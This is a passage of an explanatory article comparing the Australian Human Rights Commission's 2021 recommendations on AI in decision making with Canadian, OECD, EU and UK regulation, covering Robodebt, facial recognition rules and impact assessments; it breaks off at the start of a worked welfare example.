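# The Australian Human Rights Commission's 2021 report on AI compared with overseas regulation of the time

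## What did the Australian Human Rights Commission recommend, and what was there to compare it with?

In 2021 the Australian Human Rights Commission (AHRC) published *Human Rights and Technology*, a report on how Australia should govern new technologies. More than half of its 38 recommendations concern artificial intelligence (AI), especially its use in decisions about people, such as who receives a welfare payment, a visa, a bank loan or bail. Other governments were working on the same problem. Canada had introduced binding rules on automated decisions by its federal departments in 2019. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, agreed on AI principles the same year. The European Commission proposed a law for the European Union (EU) in April 2021, and the British government set out its plans that September.

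The AHRC is Australia's national human rights institution, an independent body that the federal parliament created through a 1986 Act. It advises the government, holds inquiries and tries to settle complaints of discrimination. It cannot make law, and ministers do not have to follow its advice.

### The project and its recommendations

Edward Santow, then Human Rights Commissioner, led the project. It drew on three years of consultation, according to *Australians Deserve Technology that Protects Human Rights* (2021), the AHRC's press release for the report. The AHRC took written submissions, held roundtables, interviewed experts and published a discussion paper in December 2019. An expert group from technology, law and science advised it. Four partners, including the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade and the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills, contributed expertise and some of the funding.

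The AHRC also paid for a poll of 1,058 adults in July 2020, which *Human Rights and Technology Final Report* (Farthing, Howell and colleagues, 2021) uses to show public demand for safeguards. Asked about automated decisions by the federal government, 88% of respondents wanted reasons, 87% a right to appeal and 85% to know that the decision was automated. Those totals combine "very important" and "quite important" answers, and the "very important" answers alone range from 59% to 68%. Nobody asked the respondents how much delay or extra cost they would accept in return for these safeguards.

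Robodebt, the popular name for an Australian federal scheme to recover welfare overpayments, came up repeatedly in the consultation. An algorithm compared the income a person had declared to the tax office with the income they had reported to Centrelink, the welfare agency. It treated a mismatch as evidence of under-reporting and automatically generated a debt notice. Some of the notices were wrong, and the people who received them were often already poor or ill. In May 2020 the government announced that it would refund $721 million to 373,000 people. The scheme used no machine learning, but the AHRC counts some forms of plain automation as AI, so its proposals cover systems like this too.

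The report sets out three principles for AI in decision making:

- Observe human rights. The government should comply with international human rights law in its own use of AI and make sure that others respect it too.
- Minimise harm. Whoever runs a system should test it before it can hurt anyone, and go on monitoring it in use.
- Be accountable. A person affected by a decision should receive reasons and be able to challenge it.

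All three apply to what the AHRC calls an AI-informed decision, meaning one in which AI is a material factor and which has a legal or similarly significant effect on an individual. Trivial help from AI is not material. AI is normally a material factor when an official relies on a score that an AI system produced, but it is not one when the official only types up the decision in a word processor that contains AI. The definition covers the process as well as the result, so it includes both the use of race as a weighted factor in a tool that predicts reoffending and the criminal sentence that follows.

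The phrase "legal or similarly significant effect" comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Farthing and colleagues explain it using guidance from the UK's data protection regulator. A decision has a legal effect if it alters someone's legal status or rights, such as access to a social security benefit. It has a similarly significant effect if it has an equivalent impact on a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices. The standard example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The AHRC adopted this threshold but not Article 22's restriction to decisions based solely on automated processing, so an AI-informed decision can be one in which a human makes the final decision.

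The table divides the recommendations on AI into seven groups, taken mainly from *Human Rights and Technology Final Report • Summary* (Farthing, Howell and colleagues, 2021).

| Recommendations | Subject | What the AHRC asked for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National strategy | A federal technology strategy that upholds human rights |
| 2–8 | Decisions by government | A compulsory human rights impact assessment (HRIA) before use, notice to people affected, an audit of existing systems, reasons, and merits review (a fresh decision on the whole case, usually by an independent tribunal) |
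| 9–13 | Decisions by companies | Notice to people affected, clear legal liability, and encouragement to carry out HRIAs |
| 14–17 | Standards and purchasing | Certification, supervised trials of new systems, and human rights conditions in government procurement |
| 18 | Discrimination | Guidance on how anti-discrimination law applies to AI |
| 19–21 | Facial recognition and other biometrics | New legislation, with a moratorium on high-risk uses until it is in place |
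| 22–23 | Supervision | An independent AI Safety Commissioner |

The other fifteen recommendations ask for digital products, broadcasting and internet services that people with disability can use and afford.

The AHRC recommended a law requiring federal agencies to carry out a human rights impact assessment (HRIA), which checks how a system would affect rights protected in international law. It recommended only encouraging companies to do the same. It wanted both to have a legal duty to tell people when AI played a part in a decision.

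### Dates

Santow sent the report to the Attorney-General, Christian Porter, on 1 March 2021, seven weeks before the European Commission published its draft AI Act on 21 April. The AHRC did not release the report to the public until late May, so the publication dates could wrongly suggest that it was a reply to the European draft.

The AHRC based its account of the EU's intentions on an earlier document, the European Commission's White Paper of February 2020. The White Paper set out policy options for public comment and suggested special rules for "high-risk" applications in sectors such as health, security and justice. Farthing and colleagues cite it as evidence that governments were moving towards regulation by risk. They also note the German government's objection that a list of sectors would miss some dangerous uses.

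Similarities between the AHRC's recommendations and the AI Act proposal therefore come from parallel work, some of it based on shared sources. Both texts, for instance, describe AI in wording derived from the OECD's. The Canadian rules and the OECD's principles are older, and the AHRC discusses both, so they may well have influenced any recommendations that resemble them. The British papers came out four months after the Australian report, too late to have shaped it.

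### Four overseas texts of unequal weight

The AI Act proposal was a draft regulation, a type of EU law that applies directly in every member state. It was not binding in 2021 because the European Parliament and the member states still had to amend and adopt it, which they did in 2024. It was aimed at companies that develop AI systems and public or private organisations that use them. Its main legal basis was the EU's power to harmonise rules for the single market, and much of it reads like product safety law, with stricter requirements for systems that pose greater risks. The European Commission also intended it to protect fundamental rights. This combination made it a different kind of instrument from anything the AHRC proposed, although it covered much of the same conduct.

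The Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers that oversees Canada's federal administration, issued the Directive on Automated Decision-Making (the Directive) in 2019. The Directive is an internal government rule that binds federal departments but not private companies. It aims to reduce the risks that automated systems pose to people and institutions when departments use them in administrative decisions, meaning decisions under legal authority that affect someone's rights or interests. Before using such a system, a department must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), which places the system on one of four levels. Of the four overseas texts, only the Directive was in force and binding in 2021. It is also the most similar to the AHRC's recommendations on government. The one large difference is that the Treasury Board can rewrite its own directive, while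 the AHRC wanted duties that only parliament could remove.

The OECD AI Principles are part of a Recommendation that the OECD's governing council adopted on 22 May 2019. An OECD recommendation has no binding force in law. Governments that adhere to it, Australia among them, make a political commitment. The principles speak to everyone who develops or operates AI, and a separate part of the Recommendation advises governments on policy. Five principles are "values-based":

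1. Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.
2. Human-centred values and fairness.
3. Transparency and explainability.
4. Robustness, security and safety.
5. Accountability.

The OECD revised the text in May 2024 but kept its five-part structure and non-binding status. The title of the second principle now includes the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, with fairness and privacy as parts of them. The OECD added wording on misinformation and disinformation, and the safety principle now calls for ways to override, repair or shut down a system that threatens undue harm. The revision also gave more weight to environmental sustainability and to responsible business conduct throughout a system's life. These changes moved the OECD's language some way towards the position the AHRC had taken three years earlier.

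The UK had the least settled position. In September 2021 its government published *Data: a new direction*, a consultation paper on data protection reform, and a *National AI Strategy*, which promised a later statement on how to govern AI. These documents show what ministers favoured, but neither created any duties.

The AHRC's report had no more legal force than the British papers. The designs of the schemes can still be usefully compared, but a recommendation is easier to write than a rule. The Treasury Board had to write rules that departments could carry out with their existing staff, and the European Commission had to win enough support for its text among 27 member states.

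### Human rights law or ethics?

By 2021 companies, governments and professional bodies had written dozens of ethical frameworks for AI, nearly all of them voluntary. The Australian government had issued its own, the AI Ethics Principles, in November 2019. It consists of eight short statements on matters such as fairness, privacy and the ability to contest a decision. Some of those who made submissions to the AHRC liked such frameworks because they are quicker to revise than legislation. Many more doubted that the frameworks worked, especially those that companies had written for themselves.

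The AHRC sided with the doubters and argued that AI should be judged against human rights law. States have already agreed on the norms of that law, and Australia has signed seven core human rights treaties. No ethical code for AI has comparable standing, and a multinational company may face a different one in every market. Courts and United Nations bodies have also spent decades interpreting human rights law. The UN committee on economic and social rights, for example, has concluded that the criteria for a benefit must be "reasonable, proportionate and transparent" and that any cut to it must follow due process. That standard can be applied to a scheme like Robodebt, while "do no harm", a common line in ethical frameworks, gives an engineer much less to work with. Unlike a voluntary code, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights also obliges a state to provide an effective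 remedy to a person whose rights it has violated.

In support, Farthing and colleagues cite a 2020 review of 47 ethical frameworks by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whose researchers found "a wide and thorny gap" between principles and practice. That is good evidence against relying on ethical codes, but it doesn't show that human rights law does better. Human rights law has a similar gap. For example, Australia ran Robodebt when it had long been a party to the treaty that protects the right to social security.

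The AHRC kept ethics and law closer together than its argument suggests. It named the OECD among the bodies that support a human rights approach, and gave the OECD AI Principles as an example of a framework that draws on law. Yet those principles have no court to interpret them and offer no remedy to anyone. They satisfy only the first of the AHRC's three grounds, agreement between states. Its real objection seems to be to codes that replace law or draw nothing from it. It accepted that a good framework can fill gaps where detailed legislation would be inappropriate. Recommendation 9 likewise relies on the government's voluntary AI Ethics Principles to encourage companies to carry out human rights impact assessments.

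The bigger problem is that Australia has no federal human rights act. A treaty that Australia has ratified becomes domestic law only when parliament legislates, and parliament has done so only partially, mostly through anti-discrimination statutes. Victoria, Queensland and the Australian Capital Territory have human rights acts, but those do not govern federal agencies. In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting welfare fraud, because its legislation breached the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. In Australia, people affected by Robodebt had no equivalent federal right to plead. They recovered their money through the government's refund and the settlement of a class action based on other law.

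So Australians could use the remedy less often than any other part of human rights law, although it was the AHRC's best argument against ethical codes. Some of the AHRC's recommendations would have narrowed this gap. Recommendation 2 would have required every federal agency to perform a check that included Australia's international obligations, and Recommendation 8 would have given people merits review of any AI-informed administrative decision. Several organisations had told the AHRC that a national charter of rights would be the most effective protection. The AHRC had long favoured a charter but did not include one in its 38 recommendations.

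### The government's response

In March 2023 the AHRC filled that gap with a detailed model for a federal Human Rights Act. Under the model, public authorities would owe people the same procedural fairness whether or not they used AI to reach a decision. Covering the launch, Brookes wrote in *National rights law needed to reduce AI risk* that the 2021 report had "never received a government response", and Biometric Update's *Australian commission calls for human rights law to curb AI bias* gave the same account. The Coalition government had lost office in May 2022 without replying, and its Labor successor does not appear to have issued a formal response since.

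Australia has moved closer to a national human rights act but still does not have one. A parliamentary committee, working at the government's request, recommended an act, and the independent MP Andrew Wilkie has introduced a bill for one. Labor has the votes to pass such a law with the Greens' support, despite the Coalition's opposition, according to SBS News' *Australia is the only major democracy without a human rights act* (2026). The Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, has said only that the government is "carefully considering" the matter, and in June 2026 SBS News judged that Labor was unlikely to act. During a United Nations review of Australia's record, the government declined to accept other countries' calls for a national act, according to a Human Rights Watch statement carried by the Australian Herald. On 20 August 2026, campaigners still asking for a law to be introduced brought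 a petition with more than 50,000 signatures to Parliament House (Taylor, 2026, *‘Time for the government to act’*).

Parliament does have a narrower bill before it. On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney, another independent MP, introduced a bill that would make federal agencies assess the risks of significant automated decisions and explain those decisions to the people affected. It would also bar agencies, with some exceptions, from automating discretionary judgements, according to the summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on a site that tracks Australian legislation. Much of this overlaps with what the AHRC asked for in 2021, but it is not a government bill.

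## Should the law regulate AI itself, or the decisions it is used for?

The AHRC opposed a general law on AI. It wanted the law to set standards for decisions, whatever tools the decision maker uses, and to single out a technology only where its use is especially dangerous. The European Commission proposed a law on AI, the AI Act. Most of the duties in that proposal depend on what a system is for, so the two positions are closer than they sound. They differ more over who should have those duties and what police may do with facial recognition.

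### The AHRC's objections

Farthing and colleagues give three reasons for not regulating AI as a technology:

- The uses of AI are almost limitless, so it is very hard to find general legal principles that suit them all.
- "AI" has no settled technical meaning. A statute built on the word could not tell people precisely what they have to do.
- People mostly feel the effects of how someone uses a technology. A law that prescribes one technique for an activity can hold back innovation for no good reason.

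The alternative is to regulate outcomes. For a certain kind of decision, a law might require the decision maker to follow a fair procedure and consider certain matters, but leave them to work out how. Much of this law already exists. A bank that refuses a loan because of the applicant's sex is discriminating, whether or not it used AI to make the decision. The AHRC thought governments should start by applying such laws better.

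In support, it quoted the High Court of England and Wales, which in 2019 heard the first major legal challenge to police use of facial recognition and said that a new technology does not always need "a bespoke legal framework". But in August 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had acted unlawfully, partly because the existing rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The case therefore supports the report's general rule less well than it supports the report's exception for biometrics. Farthing and colleagues describe the appeal in a later chapter, where they argue for new legislation on biometrics.

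The AHRC accepted that some uses of AI are risky enough to need urgent, direct regulation. Submissions to its inquiry suggested refugee status decisions and autonomous weapons as examples. The AHRC focused on facial recognition and other biometric technology. It compared these technologies with gene technology and aviation, where the law often covers both the technology and its use.

The AHRC's own recommendations do not fit the general rule very well. It declined to propose a statutory definition of an AI-informed decision because it thought it "problematic" to create rights and duties that depend on whether a decision involved AI. Yet the laws it wanted on HRIAs and on notifying people would both depend on the use of AI, so their drafters would have to define AI, or at least automation. The test of a "legal or similarly significant effect" would determine much of what the laws covered,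 but an agency with an old rules-based system would still need to know whether they covered that system.

### The rejected example was American

The AHRC cited the Algorithmic Accountability Bill, which members of the US Congress introduced in 2019 and which never passed, as an overseas example of regulating the technology. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, mistakenly named Canada instead in its summary of the report, probably because the AHRC refers readers to a box of AI definitions that includes the one from Canada's Directive but not the US bill. The AHRC names the bill only in a footnote.

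A few pages later, Farthing and colleagues cite the Directive favourably as one of several overseas models that adjust the rules to the risk. They point to its impact assessment and its rule that a human must make the final decision where the impact is high.

The American bill also mixed the two approaches. It would have had the Federal Trade Commission require large companies to assess their "high-risk" automated decision systems, and whether a system counted as high-risk depended partly on how it affected consumers.

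### What the AI Act proposal covered

The European Commission's proposed *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021) defines AI as software that is developed with at least one technique listed in Annex I and can generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set. Legal 500 (2021), a legal directory, summarises the list's three groups as machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and statistical approaches. The Commission could update the list without going through the full legislative process.

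Falling within the definition does not in itself create many duties. Those depend on the level of risk, and the accounting firm EY counts four:

- **Prohibited.** Article 5 bans four practices.
- **High risk.** The system must meet requirements on data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. It must also pass a conformity assessment, the EU procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements, before anyone sells or uses it.
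- **Limited risk.** People must know what they are dealing with, for example that they are talking to a chatbot.
- **Minimal risk.** There are no new duties.

A system could be high-risk in two ways. One was to be a product, or the safety component of a product, that already needed an outside check under EU law, as many medical devices and machines do. The other was to have a use that appears in Annex III, which covers eight areas:

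1. Biometric identification and categorisation of people.
2. Critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and electricity.
3. Education and vocational training.
4. Employment and the management of workers.
5. Essential private services and public benefits, including credit scoring.
6. Law enforcement.
7. Migration, asylum and border control.
8. The administration of justice and democratic processes.

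Most of the duties for high-risk systems fell on the provider, the company or public body that develops a system, or has one developed, to market or use under its own name. A bank that buys a credit-scoring tool would be only a "user", and would mainly have to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the tool and keep its logs. An applicant scored by the tool would be neither a provider nor a user.

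Two EU bodies objected to this in their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021): the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. They called the absence of the affected individual "a blind spot". They also pointed out that the organisation handling people's data is usually the user rather than the provider, so a police force running facial recognition would escape the requirements on providers.

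The proposal's focus on providers fits its single-market legal basis. The main concern in the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* is that member states would pass conflicting national rules. Uniform requirements for products that cross borders address that concern. Rules on how a national welfare office should reach its decisions would have been much harder to justify on that basis.

### Do the objections apply to the proposal?

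Because the uses of AI are limitless, the European Commission listed the ones that worried it, but the EDPB and EDPS pointed out that the list omitted setting insurance premiums, assessing medical treatments and health research. Article 7 allowed the European Commission to add uses after considering, among other things, whether people can opt out of the outcome, how vulnerable they are and whether the harm is reversible. These criteria come close to the attention to context that the AHRC wanted. However, any added use had to fall within the eight existing areas, and adding a ninth area would have required new legislation.

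Robodebt shows why the AHRC's complaint about the word "AI" is harder to answer. Annex III included systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits, and Robodebt was used to reclaim them. But the scheme worked by comparing income figures. That may or may not count as a "logic-based" or "statistical" approach, and the agency would have had a strong incentive to argue that it was neither.

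An EU legislative briefing, *Artificial intelligence act*, recorded calls from experts and interest groups to revise the definition of AI. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 covers systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs, and does not list techniques. Its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by humans, so a scheme like Robodebt would probably fall outside the Act.

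A rule about outcomes avoids this problem. A requirement that a debt notice rest on proper evidence of a debt covers Robodebt without anyone having to classify the software. But Australian law already required something similar, and the scheme still ran for more than three years before the Federal Court declared one of its debts invalid in November 2019. Because the rule did not help people until someone enforced it, there is a case for making agencies check a system before they use it, as both the AHRC and the European Commission proposed in some form.

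The point about use and technique is the weakest, since Annex III is itself a list of uses and the proposal did not prescribe any technique. But it still has some force, because the regulation would have covered a loan officer who refused an application using a scoring tool but not one who refused the same application on a hunch. The duties also concerned how the provider built the tool, and a provider cannot foresee everything its customers will do. The EDPB and EDPS therefore wanted users to do their own, more detailed assessment.

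The EU kept the risk tiers and the eight areas in the adopted Act. The high-risk duties, which are its central requirements, were due to start in August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

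### Britain, and Australia's later proposal

The British government shared most of the AHRC's doubts. In 2018 it agreed with the House of Lords that "blanket AI-specific regulation" would be inappropriate at that stage, and its *National AI Strategy* defends that position. The strategy argues that it would be hard to say which part of a system is the AI, that a general law could not deal with the detail of each use, and that existing regulators could respond faster than parliament could agree on a new regime. It adds that the effects of AI are hard to separate from those of other changes, such as mobile working and the power of large platforms. Britain therefore relied on existing bodies, such as the Information Commissioner's Office for data protection and the Financial Conduct Authority for banks.

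The AHRC and the British government started from similar premises but reached different conclusions. The AHRC wanted parliament to add new duties, above all for government agencies. British ministers were still deciding whether to remove some existing burdens on business, keep the current approach, or add general principles for all sectors. They acknowledged that relying on existing regulators could lead to conflicting rules between sectors, overlaps or gaps in responsibility, and regulators treating AI too narrowly as a data protection matter. The same criticisms apply to the AHRC's approach, and its proposed AI Safety Commissioner was partly meant to address them by giving regulators technical help.

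In March 2023, the UK Government published the White Paper it had planned for early 2022. The paper set out five principles, initially without statutory force, for existing regulators to apply.

Australia moved towards the European model and then away from it. In September 2024 the federal industry department proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings, including risk management, testing, human oversight and a way for affected people to challenge outcomes. The guardrails would have bound both developers and the organisations that use their systems. The department suggested using principles, such as the effect on a person's rights or legal position, to decide what was high-risk, whereas the EU had used a list. It asked whether parliament should amend existing laws one by one, pass a framework act or pass a separate AI act.

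In December 2025 the Australian government published its National AI Plan, which left out the mandatory guardrails. The plan relies on existing laws and regulators, with advice from a new AI Safety Institute. This matches the AHRC's preference for technology-neutral law, but omits the extra duties the AHRC thought such law needed.

### Facial recognition and the other prohibitions

The AHRC made its main exception for biometric technology, which identifies people, or infers things about them, from physical features such as the face. Farthing and colleagues distinguish two forms of facial recognition. One-to-one matching checks a person's claimed identity, as when a phone unlocks. One-to-many matching looks for a face in a database that may be very large, and this form makes more mistakes and has more uses in surveillance.

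In Recommendation 19, the AHRC asked the federal, state and territory governments to legislate on biometrics. Until they did, it called in Recommendation 20 for a moratorium on biometric technology in decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, or wherever the risk to human rights is high, "such as in policing and law enforcement". Unlocking a phone would remain legal. The AHRC was worried about higher error rates for women and people with darker skin, trials on real people that could do irreparable harm, and the gradual growth of mass surveillance. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the Commonwealth Bank and Herbert Smith Freehills, which was one of the project's partners, opposed even a limited moratorium.

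In Europe, Article 5 of the AI Act proposal banned police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, with exceptions. The other three bans, which Gross (2021), in *AI Act proposal*, lists in slides for the member states, had no counterpart in the AHRC's recommendations:

- Subliminal techniques that distort someone's behaviour and are likely to cause physical or psychological harm.
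- Exploiting the vulnerability of a group because of age or disability, with the same condition about harm.
- "Social scoring" by public authorities, meaning that they rate people's trustworthiness from their behaviour or personality and then treat some of them unfairly as a result.

The EDPB and EDPS thought such conditions could make the bans "meaningless in practice". They wanted the ban on social scoring to cover companies too. A compromise text from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, made this change later in 2021.

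The AHRC was stricter than the European Commission on emotion recognition. It endorsed Council of Europe guidelines that call for a ban on linking facial analysis of people's feelings to hiring, insurance or education. The European Commission's AI Act proposal did not ban emotion recognition in any setting.

### An example: live facial recognition in a street

Suppose police park a van in a shopping street. A camera films everyone who passes, and software compares each face with a watchlist. When the software reports a match, an officer decides whether to stop the person. South Wales Police used a similar system in Cardiff.

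The AHRC's moratorium would have kept the van off the street. Recommendation 20 has no exception for serious crime or missing children, although Farthing and colleagues list the search for missing people among the technology's benefits. The moratorium would have ended once suitable legislation took effect. The AHRC said this legislation should protect human rights and prohibit uses that cannot meet human rights standards, but left the details to later consultation.

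Under the European Commission's text, the police would have had to meet four conditions:

1. The member state has passed a law that allows this use. Without one, the ban is complete.
2. The search is strictly necessary for one of three purposes: finding specific victims of crime, including missing children; preventing a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life; or finding a suspect in a serious offence. The offence must be on the list for the European arrest warrant and carry a maximum sentence of at least three years.
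3. A court or an independent authority has approved this particular use as necessary and proportionate. In an emergency the police may start first and ask afterwards.
4. The use has limits of time, place and persons.

Small changes to the example give different answers.

| Who searches, and how | Could it go ahead under the AHRC's moratorium? | Could it go ahead under the AI Act proposal? |
|---|---|---|
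| Police look live for an abducted child | No | Yes, if they meet the four conditions |
| Police look live for known shoplifters | No | No, because ordinary theft is not on the list of offences |
| Police search yesterday's footage for the same shoplifters | No | Yes, as a high-risk system |
| A shop's guards look live for the same shoplifters | Probably not | Yes, as a high-risk system |

As the last two rows show, the European ban was narrow, covering only live matching by law enforcement. The proposal classed "post" identification, which uses recorded footage, as high-risk (Ni Loideain, 2021). Data protection law would still have applied to both cases.

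The EDPB and EDPS rejected these distinctions. They argued that identifying people after a political protest can deter others from protesting just as live identification can, and that private security cameras threaten privacy as much as police cameras do. They also expected that there would nearly always be enough suspects at large to justify leaving the system on. In June 2021 they called for a general ban on the automated recognition of people in publicly accessible spaces, in any context, by face, gait, voice or any other biometric or behavioural signal. In a joint statement reported by Fortune (2021), their leaders said that remote identification "means the end of anonymity in those places". Such a ban would have prohibited everything in the table, with no end date.

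The European conditions would have addressed the objection that succeeded in the South Wales case, since an outside authority would have decided who could be on the watchlist and where the van could go. They would have done less to prevent mistakes. In trials by London's Metropolitan Police, which Farthing and colleagues cite, the software reported 42 matches. Officers rejected 16 of them as not credible and lost four people in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, 14 were the wrong person. A judge's approval does not make the matching more accurate, and the proposal left accuracy to the requirements on providers. The AHRC's moratorium would have prevented such errors, but it would also have prevented the eight correct stops.

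The ban the EU adopted has applied since February 2025. It keeps the exceptions for police but raises the threshold for suspects to offences with a maximum sentence of at least four years. It also prohibits emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, which brings it closer to the guidelines the AHRC had endorsed.

Australian governments did not introduce the moratorium, and the relevant federal laws since 2021 are narrower than the one the AHRC wanted. The Identity Verification Services Act 2023 regulates the federal government's own face-matching services, mostly limiting them to one-to-one checks, but does not cover cameras that a police force runs itself. Since June 2025 people have been able to sue for a serious invasion of privacy, as Recommendation 21 proposed, but police have a broad exemption. Anyone wrongly stopped beside the van would have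 to rely mainly on general privacy, discrimination and policing law, which the AHRC had judged inadequate for this technology.

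## What had to be checked before a system was used, and who supervised?

The AHRC, the Canadian government and the European Commission all wanted risky AI systems examined before they affected people, mostly by the organisation that planned to use or sell them. They differed on what that organisation should look for, whom it should consult and who could overrule it. The OECD AI Principles call for risk management throughout a system's life but do not prescribe a particular check or supervisor.

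### The AHRC's human rights impact assessment

The compulsory HRIA in Recommendation 2 would extend beyond federal agencies to companies that make administrative decisions on the government's behalf. Before adopting a new system, an agency would consult the public, especially the people the system was most likely to affect, and would answer four questions:

1. Does the system comply with Australia's obligations under international human rights law?
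2. Does it automate any part of the decision that calls for discretion?
3. Does it provide for suitable review by human decision makers?
4. Does legislation authorise and govern it?

The question about discretion comes from a debate among Australian judges, which Farthing and colleagues describe. Justice Melissa Perry warned that governments might replace discretion with fixed rules simply because rules are easier to automate. Robert French, a former Chief Justice, thought a machine-learning system could exercise "a kind of discretionary function". The AHRC did not take a side, but it wanted agencies to identify any discretion they were automating and to follow the guidance of the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. According to the Ombudsman's 2019 guide, the authority for an automated decision is beyond doubt only if legislation specifically allows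 it.

Some submissions suggested a cost-benefit analysis instead. The AHRC agreed with the majority, which preferred a human rights test, and said an agency should proceed only with "sufficient confidence" that the system would not breach human rights. But it did not say who would judge whether that confidence was justified, so an agency under pressure to save money would be assessing its own system. The AHRC suggested combining the HRIA with the "statement of compatibility" with human rights that already accompanies each federal bill. That process has the same weakness, because the bill's sponsor provides the statement and the parliamentary committee that examines it cannot block the bill.

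HRIAs would remain voluntary for other companies because the AHRC had not found "a compelling case" for making them compulsory, though it left the question open. Recommendation 15 called for an independent body to develop a tool to help companies carry them out, and for the government to keep a public register of completed assessments. The AHRC also wanted agencies to consider requiring an HRIA from anyone who sold them a decision-making system, but this would not apply to a bank that scored its own customers.

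Parliament has not passed a law like the one in Recommendation 2. Kate Chaney's 2026 bill would come closest. A federal policy on AI in government, revised in late 2025, introduces impact assessments for some uses, but it is an internal rule that ministers can change without parliament's approval.

### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canada already had an internal rule of this kind. In the version in force in 2021, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021) made the senior official in charge of a programme responsible for completing an AIA before a system went live. It covered tools that only recommend a decision as well as those that make one. It also expressly included rules-based systems, so a department could not have avoided it by arguing that a scheme like Robodebt was not AI. It did not apply to national security systems or to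 anything a department had developed or bought before April 2020. The AHRC's proposed audit of existing government systems would have covered those older systems.

The safeguards rose with the level that the AIA assigned.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | Little or none | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Typical effects | Reversible and brief | Probably reversible and short-term | Hard to reverse and ongoing | Irreversible and perpetual |
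| Peer review | None | At least one expert reviewer, or publication in a peer-reviewed journal | As Level II | At least two expert reviewers, or publication in a peer-reviewed journal |
| Notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice, plus published documents on how the system works | As Level III |
| Explanation | General, for common results | With every refusal | With every refusal | With every refusal |
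| Human involvement | Not required | Not required | A human makes the final decision | A human makes the final decision |
| Approval | None | None | The department's deputy head, its most senior official | Treasury Board |

The biggest step is from Level II to Level III, where a human has to make the final decision. The questionnaire that sets the level has changed since 2021, but the current version, in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, illustrates the method. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The risk score becomes a percentage, and each quarter of the scale corresponds to a level. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points gets 15% off its risk score.

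A project with 95 risk points has 56% of the maximum, which makes it Level III. If the department also earns 62 mitigation points, the discount reduces the risk score to about 81 points, or 48%, and the project falls to Level II. The department's better preparation should reduce the risk, but a human no longer has to make the final decision. Under the instructions, a department that does not know an answer should also choose the lowest-scoring one, which on a risk question keeps the project's risk score down.

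The Treasury Board has since tightened the Directive. From April 2023 it extended the rules to internal matters such as hiring and security screening, and required departments to publish the AIA and the peer review findings, at least in summary, before launch, according to the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023). In 2021 departments had to publish their AIA results, but with no explicit deadline. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's amended *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also requires departments to test the model for bias as well as its data. At Level II and above, departments must now consider how a project affects people of different genders and other identities.

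### The EU's conformity assessment

Under the AI Act proposal, the provider of a high-risk system had to build in certain safeguards and then show that it had done so. The main requirements were:

- **Risk management.** The provider identifies foreseeable risks, reduces them and tests the result.
- **Data quality.** Training data must be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", and the provider must look for possible biases.
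- **Documentation.** The provider keeps a technical file, designs the system to record its operations and gives users instructions.
- **Human oversight.** The design must allow a person to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it.

The provider checked the system against these requirements in a conformity assessment. For nearly all the uses in Annex III, it did this without an outside body. It checked its own technical file and quality procedures, signed a declaration, attached the CE mark used on toys and electrical goods, and registered the system in a public EU database. An outside body was involved mainly in remote biometric identification, and a provider could do without one there if it fully applied the relevant European standards.

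Those standards would have settled much of what the law meant in practice. For example, the law would have required "representative" data without specifying how many claimants with a rare disability a provider's data should include. The European standards organisations would work out such details, and a system that met their standards would be presumed to comply with the law. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected in 2021 that this handed important choices to private bodies with little experience of fundamental rights. Engineers can agree on how to measure a difference in error rates between men and women, but affected people have a stronger claim to be heard on how large a difference the law should tolerate.

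Critics also objected that the proposal did not require organisations using AI systems to assess the effects on rights, although a welfare office knows more than its supplier about what happens to people whose payments stop. The nearest equivalent was the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR already required for high-risk processing of personal data. The EDPB and EDPS wanted the proposal to require more of users, and in November 2021 more than a hundred civil society organisations called for a compulsory fundamental rights impact assessment.

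Under Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, public bodies and private providers of public services must assess the effects on fundamental rights before first using most kinds of listed high-risk system. So must organisations that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. They have to describe who is likely to be affected, the possible harms, the human oversight and their plans if something goes wrong, and then notify the national authority. This is close to the human rights impact assessment proposed by the Australian Human Rights Commission, and for banks and insurers it goes further because it is compulsory. But they do not have to consult the public, and the authority does not have to approve the result. Most private employers are exempt, although recruitment tools count as high-risk. The duty will start in December 2027, along with the other postponed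 requirements for listed uses.

### An example: a tool that decides benefit claims

Suppose a welfare agency has trained a machine-learning tool on ten years of past decisions and wants to use it to decide claims for a disability payment. The tool grants or refuses each claim based on the form and the medical evidence, without involving an official.

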